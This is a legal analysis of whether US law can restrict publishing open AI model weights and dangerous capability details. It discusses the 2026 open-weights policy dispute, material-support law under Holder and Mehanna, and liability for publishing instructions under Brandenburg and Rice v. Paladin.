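# Legal limits on publishing AI model weights and dangerous capability details

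## What would a limit on publishing weights or capability details restrict?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. The weights are enough to run the model when combined with its architecture, which is the fixed set of calculations that use them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from the internet, run and modify. Developers and outside researchers also publish capability details, which describe the dangerous things a model can do and how people get it to do them.

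Whether United States law can restrict publishing model weights or dangerous capability details depends mainly on export controls, criminal law, and the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. One proposed answer distinguishes independent publication from coordinated assistance. Independent publication means making material available to the public without direction from, or coordination with, a particular recipient. Coordinated assistance means giving it to an identified recipient at that recipient's direction or by arrangement. Testing this distinction requires knowing what a restriction would stop people from doing.

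### What a download contains and permits

Software runs a language model by turning the user's text into numbers, combining them with the weights through many layers, and calculating a probability for each possible next fragment of text. During training, a program repeatedly compares such predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. What the model has learned is spread across the whole file of weights, so no single line states a given fact. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's briefing for companies, notes that a downloader also needs separate software to run the model.

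The reach of a limit depends on which parts of an AI system it names. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, divide AI systems into eight components, including computing power, training data, source code and weights, and argue that each can be more or less open. An open-weight developer may publish the weights but keep the training data private. Cooley warns its clients that open weights also differ from open-source software, which generally comes under standard licences that grant broad rights, whereas open weights often carry model-specific terms. A rule confined to weights would not restrict a research paper about the same model, while a rule against "open-source AI" could restrict ordinary code and data sets that pose no particular danger.

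People who have a model's weights on their own machine can run it without an account and without the developer seeing what they ask. They can also train it further on their own examples, pass copies to others, and study its inner workings in ways that a paying customer of a hosted service cannot. Licences often restrict commercial use, redistribution or the training of competing models, as Cooley describes, though a person planning a crime has little reason to respect a licence. Hardware also limits who can run the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. At one byte per parameter, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's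 memory can hold. Running a model of that size requires renting or owning much more powerful equipment, while smaller models run on a laptop.

People have used this freedom for both harm and defence. Nobel and colleagues cite WormGPT, a tool that criminals built on the open model GPT-J to write malicious software and deceptive emails. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, said in July 2026 that it had used a Chinese open model to fight off an attack on its own systems because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Neither case shows how much the open weights added to what the people involved could have done without them.

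Safeguards are weaker once a model's weights are published. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and close accounts. These safeguards are separate from the weights, so someone running a private copy can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. The results of that training are stored in the weights and included in the download, but further training can alter them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls it "very difficult" to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, although it also points to research, some of it its own, on training methods that might make them safer. How well such methods withstand someone determined to modify the model is an empirical question, and a law based on either answer could soon be out of date.

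Publication is also irreversible. Once strangers hold copies, the developer can delete the original page but cannot retrieve the copies, correct a fault in them or learn who has them. Even the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts and which argues against restrictions, says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. A developer can, however, withdraw a model that it hosts itself. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to give foreign persons access to two of its models, and the company switched them off for every customer worldwide. It could not have done this if the weights had already been on thousands of private machines. A court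 could still order the main download page to close, which would deter casual users but do little about anyone who already had the file.

### Three grades of capability detail

It helps to sort capability details into three grades. Summary findings state that a model can do something, and how well. Methods describe how someone tested for an ability or drew it out of the model, including the questions, the tools supplied, the number of attempts, and the scoring. Usable instructions are steps that a person could follow to cause harm, whether a model or a human wrote them. American law does not use these grades, but a statute that ignored the differences would treat a test score the same way as a working recipe for harm.

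Chess provides a harmless example. "This model beats nine club players out of ten" is a summary finding. A paper describes a method if it lists the test positions, gives the wording of the request and reports that the model plays better when it checks each move before answering. A winning endgame written out move by move is a usable instruction, because a beginner could copy it without understanding it.

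Summary findings help public debate the most and usually help wrongdoers the least. Anthropic published a summary finding in April 2026 when it warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding computer vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the warning accelerated the federal government's own safety work. Attackers may also have learned from the warning that such models were worth trying, but it contained no instructions for breaking into anything.

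Methods are harder to classify. Other researchers need them to check a claim, and a summary finding is much less useful if nobody can check it. But a method for drawing out a hidden ability is also a way of using it, and a set of difficult test questions with complete model answers may contain usable instructions. The danger depends partly on who has the model. If a developer hosts it, the developer can try to block a published method for eliciting a dangerous ability, but if the weights are open, readers can use the method in private. A legislature that regulated weights and methods separately could therefore misjudge the danger of both.

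### The legal vocabulary

The First Amendment binds federal and state governments. It does not require a company to publish anything or stop a developer from attaching conditions to a download. A government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication is called a prior restraint. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of later punishment, such as a fine, a prison sentence or an award of damages, because an official who can withhold permission may silence lawful speech along with unlawful speech before the public can judge either.

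Punishing the publisher after release leaves the weights in circulation, so a government that wants to prevent harm has a reason to act before release, when its constitutional power is most limited. Proposals to license models would require approval before release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) names aircraft certification, staged drug approval and nuclear plant safety rules as templates. However, aircraft are not speech, and it is disputed whether weights are.

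Another distinction is between content-based and content-neutral rules. A content-based rule applies because of the subject or message of what someone says. A ban on explaining how to draw hacking skills out of a model would be content-based, since an official would have to read the explanation to know whether the ban covered it. A content-neutral rule applies for reasons unrelated to the message, as a noise limit does. Some rules are hard to classify, such as a law covering every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Such a law looks neutral, but a challenger could argue that the legislature chose the threshold because of the content those models can produce.

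The classification usually determines how strictly a court reviews a limit. Content-based rules generally face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use the narrowest effective means. Content-neutral rules that burden speech generally face intermediate scrutiny, under which they must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no substantially more than needed. Governments often lose under strict scrutiny but often win under intermediate scrutiny. If publishing weights is not expression at all, neither test applies and the government can defend a limit far more easily. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether publishing weights is expression and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

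Criminal and civil liability also depend on a person's state of mind. Someone acts with purpose when they want a result, and with knowledge when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They act recklessly when they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. These definitions are a poor fit for publication to the world. If a million people download a model, its developer may be almost certain that somebody will misuse it but not know who, when or for what. It is hard to say whether such general awareness should count as knowledge of a crime. The question is easier when the developer is advising one identified person who has explained what they intend to do.

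### The dispute of 2026

US officials began paying serious attention to open-weight models after the release of Kimi K3. Within a day, K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for web-interface coding, which CNAS says was a first for a Chinese model. The leaderboard covers only that kind of work, and *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) judged K3 not quite as good as the frontier models, but it was close enough to alarm officials. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign developers who were "stealing from our great companies". He meant distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Reports also suggested that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

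These proposals would restrict different parties. Sanctions on Moonshot would penalise a foreign developer for the way it allegedly built its model. A ban on use would restrict American businesses that had already found the weights online. Neither would stop an American laboratory from publishing its own weights, but a broadly worded statute easily could. American companies treated the proposals as a threat to open models generally.

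More than 200 startups wrote to the administration on 22 July to oppose an outright ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The larger companies' letter followed two days later with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days, after their absence had become the focus of attention, according to Masnick. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 supporting organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

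The letter bases its case on competition, lower costs and customers' control over their own systems. On safety, it argues that attackers already use advanced AI, that defenders need models of comparable strength, and that many outside reviewers find faults sooner than one company's staff. It asks legislators to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that cheap models make more valuable. This interest doesn't refute their argument, but it makes the long list of names weak evidence on the security questions.

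Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in late July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with much of the letter's economic case but rejected its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, whereas defending a population takes years. He called for mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter control of chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. Masnick replied that Anthropic, which has released no open-weight model, wanted to ban everything that makes such models good.

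The two camps are closer on an outright ban than their dispute suggests, but they disagree about compulsory testing. Amodei's statement does not say what should happen when a model fails a test. The developer of a hosted model could release it first and tighten its controls later. That isn't possible with open weights, so a test would protect the public only if somebody could delay or stop the release, and a government power to do that looks very much like a prior restraint. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a position between the camps. It calls bans a terrible idea but says open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

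In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for reviewing cutting-edge models instead of mandatory testing. Officials described the framework privately to leading companies on 4 August. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that developers are to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release and that the administration does not plan to publish the details. AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, and Semafor's columnist pointed out that nobody approves new medicines by secret methods. The government restricts no one else's speech by keeping its own test methods private, but a rule forbidding outside researchers to publish similar tests would raise a First Amendment question.

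Press reports agree that the framework exempts open-weight models, but they describe the exemption differently. The Straits Times emphasised that it applies to Chinese developers' models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) emphasised that it applies to American companies' models. A summary of American reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), says that the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and that exempt open models might be included later if their abilities increase sharply. All these reports rely on unnamed sources. Even on the broadest reading, the framework is voluntary and does not prohibit anyone from publishing.

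### Whether any law now forbids it

In July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it all but certain that the administration would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. By mid-October, the administration had listed none over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A listing would restrict what Americans send to the company, but would not by itself make downloading its weights a crime.

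Other pressure has targeted government purchasing. In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already exclude technology from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, an industry body, had asked legislators to keep open-weight models available, citing lower costs across many sectors.

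China may reduce the supply of open weights. According to CNAS, Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. Beijing has also announced draft export controls, which Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, took as a sign of a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open release. A limit on American publishers removes little from the world's supply while foreign laboratories publish comparable weights, but it would remove more if those laboratories stopped.

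As of the start of December 2026, no federal statute or regulation appears to forbid publishing open weights as such. California nearly enacted a practical ban in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Nobel and colleagues explain that the bill would have required monitoring and other duties after release that developers of open-weight frontier models could not perform, because they cannot patch or police other people's copies. Bills on frontier models are pending in Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. For now, a person who posts weights or capability details in the United States is subject to general laws on exports, sanctions, secrets and aid to crime. Which of these laws apply depends on what the material is, how the publisher obtained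 it, where it goes and whom it is meant to help.

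## Where does the line between independent speech and coordinated assistance come from?

The proposed line comes from federal law against helping terrorists. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress could make it a crime for Americans to teach peaceful skills to a foreign group on the government's terrorism list. The Court also read the law as not covering people who advocate for such a group independently. Because the case concerned classes in international law rather than software, its relevance to model weights depends as much on the Court's reasoning as on the result.

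### The statute and its challengers

Section 2339B of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organisation. The Secretary of State designates these organisations, and a designated group can ask a federal appeals court to review the decision. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if anyone dies as a result, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the statute, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, checked in August 2026.

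Material support includes money, weapons, lodging and transport. It also includes training, expert advice, services and personnel, which people can often provide just by talking. In 2004, Congress defined two of these terms in ways that matter for technical information. "Training" covers only teaching meant to impart "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". "Expert advice or assistance" means help "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge".

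Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the group was on the list or knew that it engaged in terrorism, but not that the defendant wanted to further terrorism. Someone who hopes to turn a violent group towards peace can therefore commit the crime.

The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organisation, challenged the statute along with its president, Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge; a physician born in Sri Lanka; and five nonprofit groups serving people of Tamil descent. They wanted to help the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting for a Kurdish state in Turkey, and the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Both groups ran political and humanitarian activities alongside their attacks, and the State Department had listed both as foreign terrorist organisations in 1997.

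Fertig and his organisation planned to teach PKK members how to settle disputes peacefully through international law and how to petition the United Nations for relief. The challengers also wanted to campaign politically for Kurds in Turkey and Tamils in Sri Lanka. A plan to help the Tamil Tigers claim tsunami aid was no longer at issue after the Sri Lankan government defeated the group. The challengers sued in 1998, before anyone had charged them, and the litigation lasted 12 years.

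### What the Court took the statute to cover

The challengers argued that ordinary people could not tell a specific skill from general knowledge, and asked whether a geography course would count as training. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the challengers were not proposing to teach geography, and left harder cases to be decided when someone brought them. It said that teaching people to use international law clearly imparted a specific skill, and that advice on petitioning the United Nations clearly drew on specialised knowledge.

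Political campaigning raised a different problem, because it might count as providing "personnel" or a "service". Congress had already excluded from "personnel" anyone who acts "entirely independently" of the group. The majority read "service" the same way, partly because the statute prohibits providing a service *to* a terrorist organisation, and the justices took "to" to imply a connection between the provider and the group. Someone who campaigns for Kurdish independence on their own initiative is therefore not providing a service, even if the PKK welcomes the campaign, but someone who campaigns at the PKK's direction or in coordination with it is.

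The challengers then asked whether one conversation with any member would make an activity coordinated, whether the member had to be a leader, and whether contact through an intermediary would count. The majority declined to answer, saying the challengers had not explained how closely they meant to work with either group. It therefore left later courts to define coordination, on which liability for advocacy depends.

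The majority also described the line in more than one way. In one passage, the statute covers speech "to, under the direction of, or in coordination with" foreign terrorist groups. In another, it covers only support that the group coordinates or directs. The two versions could lead to different results for an unsolicited gift. If a programmer emails a useful file to a listed group unasked, the first version could apply because the file was sent to the group, but the second would not because the group didn't coordinate or direct the support. The proposed line for AI also leaves out unsolicited gifts, since coordinated assistance requires the recipient's direction or an arrangement with them.

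### Why the definitions matter for technical information

Much technical help falls easily within the statutory definitions. Showing a listed group's members how to retrain a particular model for a particular job would impart a specific skill. Advising them which model to choose might not teach a skill, but it would still be advice derived from technical knowledge. A lecture on how language models work, however, would probably convey general knowledge, which the Court accepted people may share even with a listed group.

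Of the three grades of capability detail, summary findings are closest to general knowledge, while methods and usable instructions are closer to specific skills. Publishing weights is not teaching in the ordinary sense, but material support also includes "property, tangible or intangible", which could cover a weights file, and services, which could cover access to a hosted model. Export law has its own tests for this kind of help.

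These definitions would not narrow the statute much for an AI engineer, since most professional advice an engineer gives comes from technical knowledge. The required connection with a listed group keeps the statute from covering every technical textbook and conference talk. An AI law that copied the definitions but left out this requirement would restrict far more speech than section 2339B does.

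### The Court's reasons

The majority thought both sides had overstated their free speech arguments. The challengers said Congress had banned pure political speech, although they could still say whatever they liked about the PKK to anyone outside the group. The government said the law regulated conduct and should face only intermediate scrutiny. But whether Fertig could lawfully speak to the PKK depended on what he said, so the law regulated speech by its content. The majority therefore called for a "more demanding" standard than intermediate scrutiny.

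It never named that standard. Bricker, in *Material Support for Terror and Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, an empirical study from 2017, reads the decision as a deferential use of strict scrutiny. The label is reasonable because content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, but the majority accepted that Congress and the executive had "adequately substantiated" the need for the ban, and strict scrutiny normally demands more. A government lawyer defending a law on AI would want to use this more lenient version of the test, and the other side would argue that it applies only to cases about foreign terrorists.

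The majority gave several reasons why even peaceful help could lead to violence. Support frees up a group's other resources, which it can spend on attacks. The justices accepted evidence that terrorist groups do not keep their charitable and violent activities apart, and that money raised for charity had paid for weapons. Outside help also gives a group legitimacy, which makes it easier to recruit members and raise funds. The PKK might even use the training to open negotiations and buy time before new attacks. The majority also thought that Turkey, a NATO ally fighting the PKK, would react badly to Americans helping its enemy, whatever their motives.

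Much of this was prediction, and the majority relied on a State Department official's sworn statement and a 1996 congressional finding that any contribution to such groups facilitates their crimes. It did not require proof that these particular lessons would contribute to an attack, because in national security matters the government must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". The majority said it would not defer to the government on what the First Amendment means, but it deferred heavily on the facts that decided the case.

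The majority also gave great weight to the fact that Congress had not restricted independent advocacy, calling this the most important sign that Congress had taken free speech seriously. At the end of the opinion, it said it was not suggesting that a law against independent speech would be constitutional, even if the government proved that the speech helped foreign terrorists. Nor was it suggesting that Congress could extend the same ban to help for domestic organisations.

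In *Holder*, the Court interpreted one statute as not reaching independent advocacy. It declined to approve a statute that did, but it did not hold that the First Amendment protects every independent publication that terrorists find useful. *Holder* is therefore good authority that Congress may punish some coordinated speech, though it doesn't guarantee a right to publish independently.

### The dissent

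Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, thought the government had not justified making these lessons a crime. He pointed out that the First Amendment also protects association, so working with others cannot by itself remove the protection for what people say. He also doubted that coordination could provide a workable line, since nobody can organise a class for a group without coordinating with it.

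Breyer's objection to the legitimacy argument is the most important one for AI. He argued that independent praise is *more* likely than coordinated praise to make a group look respectable. If the aim is to deny terrorists legitimacy, it is arbitrary to ban only coordinated advocacy. A court that accepted the legitimacy argument for banning coordinated advocacy would also have trouble rejecting it for independent advocacy. The majority answered that Congress had chosen not to ban independent advocacy, but this does not really explain why it would be less dangerous.

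He also denied that lessons in petitioning the United Nations free up resources the way gifts of "money, food, or computer training" do. He would have read the statute as punishing pure speech only when the speaker knows or intends that it will help the group's terrorist acts. Awareness of a significant likelihood that it will help would be enough. The majority replied that Congress had written such requirements into neighbouring statutes and left them out of this one.

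Scholars have criticized the decision harshly. Bricker quotes David Cole, who argued the case for the challengers, calling it a "dramatic retreat" from the Court's earlier protection of political speech. But even the dissent offers limited support to an engineer who wants to give a listed group technical help. In it, Breyer grouped computer training with money, and he mentioned an aviation expert's advice on hijacking an aircraft as the sort of help Congress plainly had in mind. The justices would probably have disagreed less about practical help with software than they did about peaceful political teaching.

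### Help for a crime rather than a group

Congress enacted a companion law, section 2339A, in 1994, two years before section 2339B. It uses the same definition of material support but does not require that the support go to a designated group. Instead, the defendant must know or intend that the support will be used to prepare or carry out a listed crime, such as a conspiracy to kill people abroad. In *United States of America v. Tarek Mehanna* (2013), which involved both statutes, the First Circuit explained that the defendant's state of mind under section 2339A must extend to the purpose of the support as well as the act of giving it.

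Suppose an engineer retrains a model for a client. If the client is a listed foreign terrorist organisation that wants help with its bookkeeping, section 2339B can apply if the engineer knows who the client is, even though bookkeeping hurts nobody. If the client is a lone American planning a bombing, section 2339B does not apply, because he is not a foreign terrorist organisation. Section 2339A could apply if the engineer knows about the plan and the bombing is a crime listed in that section.

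| | Section 2339B | Section 2339A |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A designated foreign terrorist organisation | No designated group needed |
| What the helper must know or intend | That the group is on the list or engages in terrorism | That the support is for use in a listed crime |
| Help with peaceful activities | Covered | Not covered unless the helper knows or intends that it will serve a listed crime |

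For AI developers, section 2339A fits many of the most worrying cases, because a would-be attacker may belong to no organisation. But a violation is harder to prove, since a developer who only suspects that some customers are dangerous does not know that any of them is preparing a listed crime.

### When material goes online

The same appeal shows how hard it is to apply coordination to online posts. Tarek Mehanna, a 21-year-old American, flew to Yemen in 2004. The First Circuit held that the jury could find he went to look for a terrorist training camp. He found none and came home. The following year, he began translating Arabic material into English and posting it on at-Tibyan, a website for people sympathetic to al-Qaeda. Some of the material came from al-Qaeda.

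Prosecutors charged Mehanna under both statutes and offered the jury two theories: that he had tried to provide himself to al-Qaeda as a recruit, and that his translations were a service to the organisation. The jury convicted him on all seven counts, three of which concerned false statements, and the judge sentenced him to 210 months in prison.

The trial judge had told the jurors that they could not convict Mehanna for acting entirely independently, even if he had advanced al-Qaeda's goals. To convict, they had to find that he acted in coordination with al-Qaeda or at its direction. Mehanna's lawyers objected that the judge never defined coordination and should have told the jury that it required a direct connection to the group and working directly with it. The First Circuit held that the judge had defined coordination well enough by explaining what did not count, and that neither the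 statute nor *Holder* requires a direct link. Whether there had been enough coordination was a question of fact for the jury.

That leaves much uncertainty for anyone who publishes online. If a direct link is unnecessary, dealing with a group through an intermediary may be enough. The First Circuit did not say what kind of indirect link would be enough. It also did not decide whether the evidence about the translations proved coordination, because the evidence about Yemen supported the terrorism convictions without it.

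The Center for Constitutional Rights, an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, objects on its page *United States v. Mehanna (Amicus)* that no listed organisation had asked Mehanna for the translations or received them from him. If so, the evidence of coordination was weak. The government still argued coordination to the jury, and a publisher in Mehanna's position would have learned only from the verdict whether the material was lawful.

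Commentators disagreed about how much the appeal settled. Just Security, a national security law site, concluded that the case did not become an important First Amendment precedent because the First Circuit avoided the issue of the translations. Lawfare, another legal site, published a reply arguing that the judges had to approve the jury instruction to uphold the convictions, and that their approval gives guidance. The reply is right about the instruction, but the decision provides no example of online publication that counts as coordinated. Mehanna asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in March 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. Three years later, Bricker wrote that *Holder* was still that court's only interpretation of the material support statute.

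*Mehanna* also shows that publishing a file to the whole world does not make the act independent if the person posted it because a terrorist group asked for it. Developers of open software answer strangers' questions, fix faults on request and accept contributions from people who use false names. This is coordination in the everyday sense, but a developer who has no idea that a stranger represents a listed group lacks the knowledge that section 2339B requires. A developer who finds out and keeps helping is in a much worse legal position.

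### What changes when weights go to everyone

An ordinary release of open weights has no designated recipient, and a public download page creates no special connection with any visitor. This matters because the U.S. Supreme Court took the word "to", in the ban on providing support to listed terrorist groups, to imply a connection with the group. A developer may well realise that members of a listed group can download the file, and a prosecutor could argue that the developer is knowingly providing the weights to terrorists. The same argument would apply to chemistry textbooks and online maps, whose publishers can be just as sure that some readers are dangerous.

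The majority discussed independence mostly in terms of advocacy, and weights are not advocacy. But it also wrote, more broadly, that Congress had avoided restricting any activities "not directed to, coordinated with, or controlled by" foreign terrorist groups. That wording helps a developer who publishes for everyone, though it would not help one who posts a model publicly to deliver it to a particular group.

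Developers also usually lack part of the knowledge the statute requires. Most know that al-Qaeda is a terrorist organisation, which satisfies the part about the group's status, but not that they are dealing with it. Breyer's test would not obviously protect them better, because a developer might be aware of a significant likelihood that a very capable model will help some terrorist somewhere. He designed the test for people who were already working with a known group, and it would be much harsher if applied to people who were not.

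A ban on posting weights would also lack the foreign element. The majority relied on the executive's authority over foreign affairs and on the reactions of allies, and it expressly left open the question of domestic organisations. A ban on posting weights would restrict what Americans may give to other Americans, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with terrorism. If weights are speech, it would also burden speech more heavily, because a developer could not share the weights with the public at all, whereas Fertig could still teach international law to anybody outside the listed groups.

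Not all of the Court's reasons hold after these changes, but the argument about resources holds up best. A model that translates documents or writes code saves labour that a group can redirect to violence. This is equally true whether the group's members download the model from a public page or receive it from a sympathiser. If the argument justifies banning the sympathiser's help, it also supports banning the public page. Breyer's complaint about legitimacy applies here too, because the danger exists on both sides of the legal line.

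Coordinated help can be tailored to the recipient's aims. A helper who knows what the group is trying to do can choose a suitable model, retrain it for the task and fix what goes wrong. That is a sound reason to treat such help as more dangerous than publication in many cases, though a skilled group might need nothing beyond the file. The case for the line is stronger when it also rests on blame and on the effect on other people's speech. The person who helps a known terrorist group has chosen whom to help, and punishing that choice leaves everyone else free to publish.

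The argument from legitimacy mostly fails, because downloading a public file doesn't improve a terrorist group's reputation. The argument about allies is also weaker, since Turkey would have less reason to resent a model that its own government could download than lessons given specifically to the PKK.

If Congress held hearings on open weights and made findings about the foreign groups that use them, judges would probably defer at least partly to those findings. But a finding that every contribution to a terrorist organisation does harm is easier to defend than a finding that every release of a capable model does. Most people who receive a released model will use it harmlessly, so the government would need better evidence about the particular model and what it adds.

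*Holder* therefore solidly supports a law against knowingly retraining a model for a listed group, which section 2339B probably already prohibits. *Holder* gives much less support to a ban on posting the same model for everyone. The hardest case is a developer who has no contact with any group but posts a model in the hope that a reader will use it for an attack. Section 2339A does not require a designated recipient, and its wording focuses on what the provider knows or intends. The trial judge in *Mehanna* applied the coordination requirement to the section 2339A charges as well, but the First Circuit did not need to decide whether every such charge requires it. For a publisher who means to cause harm, intent may matter more than coordination, as it does in the federal law on publishing dangerous instructions.

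## When is publishing dangerous instructions a crime?

Federal law makes it a crime to publish instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the publisher intends somebody to use them for violence. It is also a crime to give such instructions to a particular person who the giver knows is planning violence. Both offences are in section 842(p) of title 18, which is the closest federal law comes to banning the publication of dangerous capability details. Neither covers a publisher who only realises that some unknown reader may do harm. The Supreme Court has never settled how the First Amendment treats instructions, so it is unclear whether Congress could punish that publisher too.

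### A test written for advocacy

The usual starting point is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Under this test, a state can imprison a speaker for urging an angry crowd to burn down the building in front of them, but not for arguing that revolution will someday be necessary.

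*Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement makes sense for advocacy because other people usually have time to argue back. It makes less sense for instructions, because someone who already wants to build a bomb doesn't need persuading, and counterarguments don't make a correct recipe less effective. The reader may also spend months collecting materials, so the harm is rarely imminent when the instructions appear. Applied literally, *Brandenburg* would protect nearly every manual, including one intended to help murderers. But if courts drop the imminence requirement, they need another way to protect chemistry textbooks, crime novels and security research.

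Courts have mostly looked for a link between the instructor and a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes appeals courts rejecting *Brandenburg* defences from people who helped clients prepare fraudulent tax returns, gave instructions for making illegal drugs, or taught a group to build bombs for an expected civil disorder. It concludes that Congress could apparently ban violent instruction only when the instructor intends someone to act on it, or knows with some specificity that someone will.

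A later Supreme Court decision, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), contains a statement that favours publishers. The Court said the government may not ban speech because it raises the chance of a crime "at some indefinite future time". That case concerned computer-generated sexual images of children, which the government feared would encourage abuse. Working instructions for making a weapon contribute to a crime more directly than images that might encourage one, so a court could apply the statement only to speech that encourages crime.

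### The murder manual case

On 3 March 1993, James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Lawrence Horn, Mildred's former husband and Trevor's father, had hired him. Horn stood to collect Trevor's $2 million settlement for paralysing injuries if Trevor and Mildred died. Investigators found a copy of *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* in Perry's apartment. Judge Luttig (1997), in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, compared the 130-page book with the crime point by point and found that Perry had followed its advice on everything from finding a client to disposing of the weapon.

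The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for damages, arguing that it had aided and abetted the murders. Paladin asked the trial judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. For that motion only, it conceded that it intended criminals to use the book and knew they would use it to commit murder for hire, according to an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. It also conceded that it had assisted Perry in these murders. The only question left was whether the First Amendment protected Paladin anyway.

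The trial judge held that it did. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judge applied the incitement test and found that the book was unlikely to incite imminent crime. The Fourth Circuit unanimously reversed in November 1997. Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, but *Hit Man* gave detailed practical help that left little to the reader's judgment. He relied on *United States v. Barnett* (1982), in which the Ninth Circuit had refused to treat publication as a complete defence to aiding drug manufacture. In his view, a wide audience made no difference if the publisher's purpose was to help commit crimes.

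Paladin's supporters, who included major broadcasters, warned that the ruling would make film studios and newspapers liable whenever someone copied a crime. Luttig replied that a broadcaster in a copycat case almost never intends to help the criminal, and that courts could rarely infer such intent from the broadcast itself. His answer protects ordinary publishers only as long as courts require proof that the publisher's purpose was to help the criminal.

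The ruling's reach is less clear without Paladin's concessions. Luttig left room for a stricter rule about intent by accepting that the First Amendment may sometimes prevent liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" of misuse (*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, abridged for students by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). The case therefore strongly supports liability for publishers who want to help criminals, but does not establish it for those who only know that criminals will read what they publish.

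Even without the concession about intent, the Fourth Circuit thought a jury could infer Paladin's purpose from the book's stated aim, its praise of murder, Paladin's marketing, and the lack of other plausible uses. That reasoning matters more for future cases, since few publishers will admit such intent. It would apply easily to a model that someone has retrained and advertised for one type of attack, but much less easily to a general-purpose model, because hardly anything about the file or its marketing would suggest a criminal purpose.

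Paladin's concession that it had assisted Perry also meant that the relatives did not have to prove the book gave him substantial help. That would have been difficult, because much of the book's advice reportedly came from mystery novels and films, and Perry might have killed three people without it. A plaintiff suing over open weights would face the same problem, and would also struggle to show which model an attacker used and what information it gave him.

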